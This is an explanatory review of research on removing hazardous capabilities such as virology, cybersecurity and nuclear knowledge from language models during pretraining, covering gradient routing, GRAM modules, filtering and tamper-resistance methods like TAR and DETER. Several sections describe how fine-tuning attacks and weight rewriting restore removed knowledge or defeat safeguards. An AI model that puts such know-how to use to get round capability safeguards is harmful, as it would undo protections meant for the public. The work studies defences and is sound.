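Hiding 1 percent of the labels let about 7 million Spanish tokens past the filter, and the filtered model learned a good deal of Spanish from them. The SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. It was also slightly worse at English than the filtered model, about level with where that model was after 80 percent of its training. This weaker English doesn't explain the SGTM model's poor Spanish, because its Spanish loss was higher than the filtered model's at any given level of English.

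They also measured leakage, the amount of unlabelled Spanish that effectively reached the permanent weights. They found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the SGTM model's Spanish loss, then divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training data:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20 percent of the labels hidden, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7 percent, whereas a filter's leakage is 100 percent by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the labels hidden, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

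These figures may be too low, because Shilov and colleagues did not correct the leakage measurements for near-zero word probabilities, which inflate the loss, as they did for their main results. The test was also an easy case, since Spanish has a largely separate vocabulary and the stories with hidden labels were a random sample, unlike the passages a real classifier would miss.

A further test varied how often Spanish stories were missed and how often English stories were wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering across most of the range, with the largest advantage when the classifier caught 40 to 80 percent of the Spanish. Filtering matched it only when the classifier caught all of the Spanish. SGTM harmed English performance most when the classifier was good, so a developer with excellent labels has little reason to use it.

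### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used labelling errors from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article one label, so an article about a disease could be labelled medicine and still contain a lot of biology.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The table shows each model's compute penalty, the share of compute that ordinary training could have saved:

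| Compute penalty | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on culture, geography and history because more of their training was on those subjects. Part of SGTM's training was on biology articles that could not improve the permanent weights, which probably accounts for some of its 5 percent penalty.

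SGTM removed the most biology and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. But it damaged them far more than the weak filter, which achieved a 95 percent penalty on biology. Whether the extra removal is worth the extra damage depends on how dangerous the last few percent are. The 99 percent figure is uncertain because the smallest unfiltered comparison model had about 1.8 percent of the largest one's compute, so the estimate extends the fitted curve beyond the data. Repeating the experiment with military topics instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

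In principle, one SGTM run could produce two models, a full version for trusted users and a public version without the deletable weights. In the main configuration, the full version was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85 percent before deletion. Sixty-four units and one head per block may not be enough to learn all of biology. A looser configuration, with more deletable units and fewer restrictions on what biology text could change, lowered the penalty before deletion to 30 percent, and the penalty after deletion was still 88 percent. A developer who wants both versions therefore has to accept weaker removal.

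### Recovery fine-tuning

Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the biology by fine-tuning each model on equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted the biology tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

| Removal method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU applied to the unfiltered model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

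Ninety-two million tokens is about two thirds of the biology text in the dataset, so the SGTM model had to relearn much of the subject. The small differences between SGTM and the filters probably mean little.

SGTM could be resisting the attack partly because its model is weaker overall. To check, the researchers repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were no better than the SGTM model on general text. In this comparison, SGTM resisted the attack for about as long as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially. Like the filtered models, an SGTM model could presumably use biology that someone pastes into the prompt.

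### Absorption

The deletable weights tend to take up related knowledge from unlabelled text, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that training on labelled text first creates features in the deletable weights that are useful for the wider subject. The model then uses those features on similar unlabelled text, which lowers its error and so leaves less for the permanent weights to learn, as in the example with two weights.

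This explanation requires both sets of weights to be active on unlabelled text, and a comparison with DEMix, an older method, supports it. DEMix gives each domain its own MLP and uses only one at a time. In the test with tree stories, deleting the tree MLP made the model worse at those stories only when every label was present. When any labels were missing, deletion improved its predictions, because the other MLP had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled tree stories.

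Absorption can also spread from a few words to a subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and restricted what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its internal representations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words.

They then routed 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved weights badly damaged the model, raising the loss on general web text by 1.94 nats, even more than on biology papers (1.69). They repaired it with brief training on web text and then retrained it on two biology documents. Afterwards, the loss on biology papers was still 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure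 (0.17). This is decent evidence that the effect extends beyond the labelled words, but the effect is small and the model needed repair.

To test absorption more directly, Shilov and colleagues gave their bilingual SGTM model new stories without any masking. They measured how strongly each story would change the two sets of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Once the model had specialised, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the deletable weights, and changed them much more than English stories did.

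In the same measurements, Spanish stories changed the permanent weights almost as much as English ones did, which seems to imply substantial leakage, yet the model had learned very little Spanish from unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but they didn't test this. They measured a model trained with perfect labels, so the results show where a specialised model would store what it learns from missed text, but not how well a model would specialise if many labels were missing from the start. Roland and colleagues have since tested GRAM, their extension of gradient routing to several modules, with half the labels missing.

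Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) add some indirect evidence in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They retrained the Wikipedia model six times, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps. The more SGTM they used, the further the model's representations of biology moved from those of other subjects. Representations of medicine, chemistry and environment articles also moved away from the rest, but three to four times less, even though training had treated these articles the same as the rest. Wybitul et al. suspect that the deletable weights were absorbing unlabelled biology in those articles.

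They applied three unlearning methods to the finished models instead of deleting anything. For the same rise in biology loss, the models with the most SGTM training had about a quarter of the usual damage to other subjects with two of the methods, and about three quarters with the third. Separating subjects during training may therefore help even if the developer doesn't decide what to remove until later.

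Absorption can also take up harmless knowledge, which may explain why SGTM damaged the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment more than the weak filter did. The method does not identify which parts of a medical article a developer would want to keep.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Absorption works by keeping knowledge out of the permanent weights, so it can't be expected to remove what is already there. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. These models replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The researchers added new experts, trained them on hazardous biology while protecting the old ones, and then deleted the new ones.

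One of Jin and colleagues' models, Intern-S2, originally scored 83.4 percent on WMDP biology. With SGTM's masking rule alone, it scored 68.4 percent after deletion. Their full method, REX, also excludes the new experts when the model trains on general text and trains the router to send hazardous text to those experts. With REX, the model scored 64.3 percent after deletion, so most of the knowledge was still in the old weights. They then used RMU to remove the remaining knowledge, which lowered the score to 29.6 percent.

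Fine-tuning reversed the effect of RMU. After training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life sciences left out, the model's score rose to 64.6 percent, almost exactly where it had been before RMU. Another model, Qwen3.5, fell from 62.9 to 32.4 percent with RMU and returned to 63.0 percent with fine-tuning. In both models, the effect of deleting the experts survived fine-tuning.

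The headline results are better, with lower scores (55.0 percent for Intern-S2 and 42.8 percent for Qwen3.5), because the new experts were attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model has to start without those experts. The higher scores are therefore a better guide to what happens after release.

### Separate neurons for each source

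SGTM reserves one set of weights for one subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives every source its own set, where a source can be a single article or a group of documents. These models are called NULLs.

The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million articles treated as a source. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons that were always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. While the model trained on an article, the article's title determined which 100 sink neurons were active. Any two articles share only one or two sink neurons on average, so millions of articles can use the same pool with little overlap.

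Nobody has to label which facts are specific to an article. The shared neurons learn from every article, so updates from other articles constantly disturb whatever they learn about a rare fact. An article's sink neurons face much less interference and learn the fact first. This removes the prediction error, so training stops reinforcing the fact in the shared neurons. Training continues to reinforce facts in the shared neurons if they appear in many articles.

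To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sink neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to correct answers and to plausible wrong ones. The model lost facts found only in the removed article but kept facts that appeared elsewhere, closely matching a model retrained without the article. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. On four general benchmarks, the model did about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

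They also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With the books' neurons switched off, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model never trained on them. The unlearning method NPO failed within 10 fine-tuning steps.

A publisher's takedown request calls for keeping shared facts, but keeping them is a problem for capability removal. If a method for growing a virus appears in 50 papers, deleting one paper should leave the model's knowledge of the method intact. What all 50 papers have in common is also most likely to end up in the shared neurons, which the developer can't delete.

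Deleting all 50 papers separately would not solve this, and it would also harm other sources. In the Wikipedia model, each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Permanently deleting the neurons of one article would cost every other article about 1 percent of its own, but deleting those of 100 articles would wipe out about 72 percent of the pool:

1 − (1 − 100/8,000)^100 ≈ 0.72

Switching neurons off at run time avoids this damage, but it works only if the developer controls the model, because anyone with the weights could switch the neurons back on.

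A developer could instead treat all of virology as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. As with filtering, virology passages that the labels missed would be a problem, because they would train the shared neurons and those of other sources. Ghosal and colleagues only tested removing sources they had defined in advance, so it is unclear how much of a broad subject would remain after deletion.

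## GRAM: one model whose capabilities can be switched on and off

Filtering needs a separate pretraining run for each capability profile. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is meant to produce every profile in a single run. Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio, developed it with researchers at Anthropic and published it in July 2026. Each sensitive subject has its own small module, and after training the developer decides which modules each group of users gets.

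### The layer

In a GRAM block, each token's representation passes through a large core MLP and through the module of every subject that is switched on, and the layer adds up the results:

output = core(h) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h)

Here h is the representation entering the layer, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core MLP is always on, so a developer who deletes all the modules is left with a standard transformer.

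Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router that learns where to send each token. Labels on the training data control the switches during training, and the developer controls them afterwards. In the main experiment, each module had 640 hidden units, compared with 6,400 in the core MLP. The attention layers and everything else outside the modules count as core parameters.

### Core batches and virology batches

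On a virology batch, the core and the virology module are on and the other modules are off. The batch always updates the virology module. The core parameters also contribute to the prediction, but the batch updates them only with a certain probability, which the paper calls auxiliary spread.

The core is on and learns from every batch of general text. With another probability, called core robustness, the training program also switches on one randomly chosen module, which learns from that batch too.

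Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler rule that freezes the general weights (the core) whenever the model trains on virology. This rule corresponds to an auxiliary spread of zero and is close to how SGTM treats labelled text. In the main experiments, though, the core learned from 30 or 50 percent of the batches on sensitive subjects.

The researchers tested the effect of varying auxiliary spread in a small model trained on children's stories. The scores are compute ratios, where 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as a baseline trained on everything. The last column is the score on removed subjects after recovery fine-tuning.

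| Auxiliary spread | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Raising the probability makes the core better at both general text and the special subjects, including the abilities that the developer wants to delete. As a result, more of what the model learned about those subjects remains after the modules are removed. At a probability of 1, fine-tuning brings back nearly all of that knowledge.

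Modules that are never trained on general text worsen the model's performance on it when they are switched on. The core robustness setting addresses this problem. At a value of 0, the core score was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it was about 0.93 in both cases. At a value of 1, the core is never trained without modules, and its score with all modules off fell to 0.79.

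Higher core robustness also makes the modules less specialised, and the retain score fell from 1.05 to 0.92 over the full range. A module for a rare subject can end up training mostly on general data. Core robustness was only 0.2 in the main experiment, but virology made up so little of the data that the published settings imply its module trained on six or seven general batches for every virology batch.

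### DEMix and LoRA branching

GRAM's idea of one module per subject comes from *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021). DEMix replaces every MLP layer with a set of full-size MLPs, one for each domain, and a document's label determines which one processes it. The domains share the attention layers and embeddings but no MLP.

DEMix worked well in its original setting, which had eight large domains such as court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. Gururangan and colleagues also tested it as a removal method, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Switching off a domain's MLP raised the average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on the domain. Switching off the MLP therefore raised the loss about 86 percent as much as leaving the domain out of training did. The researchers warned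 that removal does not guarantee complete forgetting, because text from every domain also trains the shared parts of the model.

In LoRA branching, the developer trains a base model on core data only, freezes it, and trains one adapter for each sensitive subject. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding to it the product of two much thinner matrices. In the 800-million-parameter model, a 1,600 by 6,400 weight matrix has about 10.2 million entries, while the adapter's two matrices, 1,600 by 128 and 128 by 6,400, have about 1 million in total. The developer also trains the adapters on some core data so that they don't degrade the model's general abilities.

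Deleting an adapter leaves the base model unchanged, and that model was trained on filtered data. LoRA branching is therefore hardly a removal method, since it adds the dangerous knowledge last and keeps it separate. However, an adapter may not be able to hold enough of that knowledge. Roland and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, which follows the same steps but updates all the weights in a separate copy of the model for each subject.

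### Switching off story topics

The first experiment trained a model with 26 million parameters on Simple Stories, a set of 2 million children's stories written by a language model and sorted into 48 topics. Four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) each got a module, and the other 44 served as core data.

For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models, one on the core data alone and four on the core data plus one topic each. They then tried to restore the missing topics by fine-tuning for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each.

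| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branching | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was very close to filtering on every measure. MaxEnt removed the least, and fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that removal. LoRA branching and full fine-tuning had lower forget scores than filtering, but those scores alone make the two methods look better than they are. Their core scores were also lower, and a model that is worse at stories in general will be worse at stories about aliens.

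The forget scores are high because most of the text in a story about the past is not specific to that topic. Roland and colleagues found that, with every module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines and 0.69 on aliens, but 0.85 on cultural traditions and 0.90 on bygone eras. The filtered model had nearly the same four scores. This match is better evidence for GRAM than the averages are, because a model that was merely damaged would be unlikely to reproduce the pattern topic by topic.

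The difference also shows in what the models write. One test story begins with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The baseline continued it with a spaceship and a green alien, and GRAM with the alien module on also wrote about an alien. With the module off, GRAM wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model wrote about a dancing broomstick and a talking robot.

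DEMix did badly on everything, so its low forget score doesn't show that it removed a capability selectively. The paper attributes the poor performance to the missing shared MLP. Without one, each topic's MLP had to learn ordinary English from that topic's stories alone, a small part of the data. That explains the retain score of 0.18, but less obviously the core score of 0.25, since the core MLP had 44 topics to learn from. If the researchers kept DEMix's original rule of training equally on every domain, the core MLP would have had only a fifth of the batches, which would fit its low score.

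A further test raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at a fifth. Core scores stayed around 0.88 and retain scores around 0.90. Forget scores rose a little as the number of topics increased, but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. So GRAM can probably handle more subjects than a developer would want to restrict, at least when the subjects are as easy to tell apart as story topics.

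### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of core data, mostly educational web pages and code. Each sensitive subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total. The virology text came from biomedical papers, the nuclear text from papers and US government research reports, and the cybersecurity text from papers on security, networks and operating systems.

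The researchers put general scientific papers in the core data and prepared them the same way as the specialised ones. Otherwise, a model might score better on virology papers simply because it had learned how citations and section headings look.

The scores below are averages over five capability profiles, one with nothing but the core and four with one subject added.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget after recovery | Pretraining runs |
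|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 |
| LoRA branching | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1 |

Full fine-tuning also performed similarly to filtering, but it needs a complete copy of the model for each profile. All the methods except filtering used the same total training compute.

GRAM and LoRA branching removed about as much capability as filtering did, with a fifth of the compute. They also did better than filtering on the subjects meant to be kept. Roland and colleagues think GRAM benefited from training on all four subjects, since papers on one can help with another. GRAM's training also sampled virology, cybersecurity and nuclear text at three times its share of the data, and Lisp at four times, which probably helped.

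Recovery fine-tuning used about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeated up to 200 times. It raised GRAM's forget score by 0.09, and the scores of filtering and LoRA branching by 0.05. The difference is small next to MaxEnt's increase of 0.45, but it suggests that the GRAM core had kept a little more knowledge of these subjects than its first score showed. That would make sense, because the core had learned from half of the batches on sensitive subjects.

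The scores vary widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The 0.76 means that GRAM, with its cybersecurity module off, still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did about three quarters of the way through its training.

This mostly reflects the core data rather than a flaw in GRAM. The LoRA base model never trained on the cybersecurity papers, yet it still scored 0.72 with only the virology adapter attached. Ordinary code, web pages and computer science papers evidently teach a model most of what it needs to predict such papers. Lisp's notation, by contrast, looks like little else in the core data, so Lisp pulls the average forget score well down. The 0.54 average therefore makes hacking look much more restricted than it is.

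The researchers also shaded the words in individual sentences by how much the model's loss on each word rose when a module was off. In a sentence about herpes, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely changed on the grammatical words around them. They picked the sentences as illustrations, but the pattern is what one would expect if the module held knowledge of the subject and the core held knowledge of the language.

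### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained GRAM models at seven sizes, using more text for the larger ones, and compared them with filtering and LoRA branching. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so the forget scores are averages over cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

| Parameters | GRAM forget | Filtering forget | GRAM after recovery | Filtering after recovery |
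|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM and LoRA branching both followed filtering closely at every model size. General ability also held up, and GRAM's core score stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. GRAM's retain score at 5 billion parameters is unreliable because the training procedure changed at that size.

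Removal clearly improved with scale, but the improvement seems to be slowing. The forget score fell by 0.06 between 800 million and 2 billion parameters and by only about 0.01 between 2 and 5 billion. The two largest sizes had one run each, so the slowdown could be noise. Even so, it is risky to assume that a model a hundred times larger would score far lower.

The recovery scores improved faster, partly because the attack stayed the same size while the models and their training data grew. The attack used half a million tokens, which is about 22 percent of the text that the smallest baseline was trained on for each subject, but only about 0.2 percent for the largest. At 50 million parameters, the attack was enough to raise performance on the removed subjects above the baseline. An attacker with a larger model would presumably use more text.

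### Turning on several modules at once

GRAM and LoRA branching performed about equally well in the main test. A version of the abstract for Roland and colleagues' ICML paper had said that GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but the July results, in which LoRA had a tuned mix of training data, don't show that advantage. LoRA is also simpler, since it needs only ordinary pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The case for GRAM depends on two further experiments.

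One of them switched on all four modules together, a combination that the model had never trained with.

| | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, virology only | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| GRAM, all modules | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| LoRA, virology only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| LoRA, all adapters | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

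Turning on the other three GRAM modules barely changed virology performance, though it lowered general performance by 0.06. Combining the LoRA adapters lowered general performance much more, by 0.19, and turning on the cybersecurity adapter along with the others improved cybersecurity performance by only 0.07.

This matters because the number of possible profiles doubles with each added subject. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 profiles, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. A developer using LoRA could train an extra adapter for each combination that customers ask for, which is manageable for a handful but not for hundreds.

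Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference. Randomly activating modules on general text may be responsible, because it lets the core and the modules adjust to each other. A LoRA adapter also trains on some general text, but the base model is frozen and can't adjust to the adapter. Nobody has tested this by changing one of these features at a time.

### Half the labels missing

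In the other experiment, the researchers trained models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA branching treated the unlabelled text as core data. GRAM switched on every module for this text and trained all the parameters on it. The modules were much smaller in this experiment, each 1.25 percent of the size of the baseline's MLP.

| Method | Core | Forget | Forget after recovery |
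|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branching | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The filtered model learned most of the sensitive material from the unlabelled text. GRAM learned from the same text, but deleting its modules removed much more of the material than filtering did. The researchers attribute this to absorption, the tendency of a specialised module to take up similar unlabelled text, although they haven't examined the mechanism directly.

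After recovery fine-tuning, GRAM's lead over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09, because GRAM's score rose by 0.16 while filtering's didn't change. The filtered model had already learned the subjects, so it had little left to recover. GRAM's rise suggests that some of the unlabelled material had reached the core, where deletion made it harder to use but didn't erase it. The 0.09 gap is more relevant for a model with public weights.

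As with the Spanish stories, the missing labels were a random sample, which is probably an easier test than a real classifier's errors. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as future work.

### Giving different users different models

A company that runs its own models could store one GRAM model and choose which capabilities to switch on for each request. In the 800-million-parameter model, the four modules add about 197 million parameters, or roughly a quarter. Storing five filtered models instead would take five times the storage of one.

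A module can also be partly switched on. The researchers multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number rose, the model improved steadily on that module's subject, while its general performance stayed flat. LoRA adapters behaved the same way. It's less clear who would want partial access, since half of the loss improvement on virology papers doesn't correspond to any particular set of safe virology questions.

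For an open-weight model, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing but keep the full model on its own servers. Anyone who stole the full model would get every module, so GRAM protects much better against users and downloaders than against thieves. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned this line of work as a possible way to make them safer.

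Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is "not sure it ever will be". Fitting it into a commercial training pipeline would take a lot of engineering, and the experiments leave out most of what happens to a model after pretraining.

The main omission is instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. If the modules are off during this stage, they may no longer fit the core when someone switches them on. If the modules are on and the training examples touch on virology, the core could learn some virology from those examples.

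All the scores also measure how well the models predict text. Nobody has tested a GRAM model on planning a virology experiment or breaking into a computer, with the relevant module on and then off.

Entanglement may be the hardest problem, because better training rules can't fix it. The cybersecurity score of 0.76 is an example. A developer could lower that score by moving more of the computer science papers and code into the module, but the model would then be worse at programming for everyone without access to the module.

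### Knowledge that a model can work out

One question discussed on the forum version of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues is whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release and work out missing knowledge themselves.

There is already mild evidence that models can fill gaps left by removed training data. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained their model without certain Wikipedia articles, it still favoured the correct answer over plausible wrong ones for some facts that only those articles contained, presumably because it could infer them from related articles. Inferring simple facts on a lenient test is far from reconstructing a laboratory method, but the model had only 1 billion parameters.

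The reply in the forum discussion was that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both methods would still be worth having. The developer of a closed model can see when someone feeds it large amounts of virology text, and can step in before it gives dangerous instructions. A model that has to process millions of tokens first also needs more compute than one already trained on the subject.

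The point about monitoring seems right for closed models, if the developer monitors their inputs. The extra compute is a weaker defence, because reading a library of papers takes little compute compared with training a model and gets cheaper over time. The reply also covers only material that the user supplies. If a model could derive the missing steps from general biology, the prompt would contain no suspicious documents.

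## Suppressing a subject during pretraining to slow relearning

Filtering and gradient routing can keep a model from learning a subject during pretraining, but anyone who downloads the model can still train it on the missing material. Some researchers therefore want a model that also learns the subject slowly afterward, even from good data.

### Ignorance and slow learning

In a tiny model, the output on virology text is w × u, the correct output is 1, and training can change both weights. Two copies of this model both have w = 0, but u is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both copies output 0, so testing their answers can't distinguish them.

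Training changes w in proportion to u. With a step size of 0.5, one step raises w to 0.5 in one copy and to 0.05 in the other, and the outputs become 0.5 and 0.005. The copies performed equally badly before this step, but the same example changed the first copy's output 100 times as much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use a similar example to argue that unlearning methods control a model's current outputs but not what it can learn later.

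*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that having little or no information about a subject isn't enough to guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly. The paper constructs a model that contains no information about the target but learns it in a single training step.

They also tested two of the Deep Ignorance models, one filtered and one unfiltered. It is possible to rewrite a model's weights cheaply so that every output stays the same but fine-tuning acts on them differently. They did this to both models and fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps:

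| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once an attacker can choose how to write the weights. That conclusion is stronger than their results support. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although the gap is uncertain because there were only three runs, with a spread of about 5 points. An attacker might also be able to make the unfiltered model learn faster. But the experiment does show that a difference in relearning speed can come from something other than missing knowledge.

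### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to slow relearning with TAR (tampering attack resistance), described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose hazardous knowledge they had already suppressed by unlearning. In each of 750 rounds, they simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps and adjusted the original weights so that the attacked model would still do badly on hazardous topics. Another term in the loss protected general ability.

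The results looked strong. After 26 kinds of attack, the model averaged 35.2 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions, compared with 64.9 percent for RMU and 70.5 percent for a model with no defence. However, its accuracy on other subjects dropped by about 11 percentage points.

Much of this resistance depended on chance. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack brought biosecurity accuracy above 60 percent. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the attack's first few training steps so unstable that they wrecked the model, and a small change to the training schedule avoided this. The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but its current version claims hundreds.

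Qi and colleagues also found more damage than the original tests had shown. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Most of this harm was not visible in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which fell only from 65.7 to 55.0 percent.

The benefits of other defences of this kind have also been hard to confirm. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that includes versions of TAR and six other defences, found no benefit from one called RSN-Tune, even using its original code.

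### How DETER works

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, repeatedly suppresses the subject while the model is still learning everything else. It doesn't simulate attacks. As in the token-filtering experiments, the model trains on educational web pages, medicine is the subject to remove, and biology is the most closely related subject to keep.

A classifier ranks the pages by how medical they are, and the researchers remove the highest-ranked ones until 20 percent of the tokens are gone. In their tests, this removed 99 percent of medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed weren't medical. They use the highest-ranked quarter of the removed text as the suppression set, and about 94 percent of its documents are medical.

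Pretraining then uses two kinds of step:

ordinary step: weights ← weights − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

suppression step: weights ← weights + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression, usually 5. One suppression step follows every 50 ordinary steps. The plus sign makes the suppression step gradient ascent, which can ruin a model that has finished training, but in DETER the ordinary steps between suppression steps keep rebuilding the model's general abilities.

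The formulas leave out the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes using running averages of past ones. DETER keeps one set of averages for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used a shared set in a model with 224 million parameters, suppression looked much stronger, with medical loss 25.2 nats above the unfiltered model's instead of 8.1. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the model relearned medicine sooner than the one with separate sets. The shared set also raised loss on biology abstracts by 54.1 nats, compared with 2.0 for separate sets.

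Suppression adds about 2 percent to pretraining compute. Storing the second set of averages increases the memory needed for the weights, gradients and averages by a third to a half.

### Results up to 1 billion parameters

To test resistance, Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of attack as Rathi and Radford, fine-tuning each model on PubMed papers until it matched the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. They compared DETER with document filtering alone, with token filtering, and with RMU applied to the filtered model. The table gives the millions of tokens each one needed:

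| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

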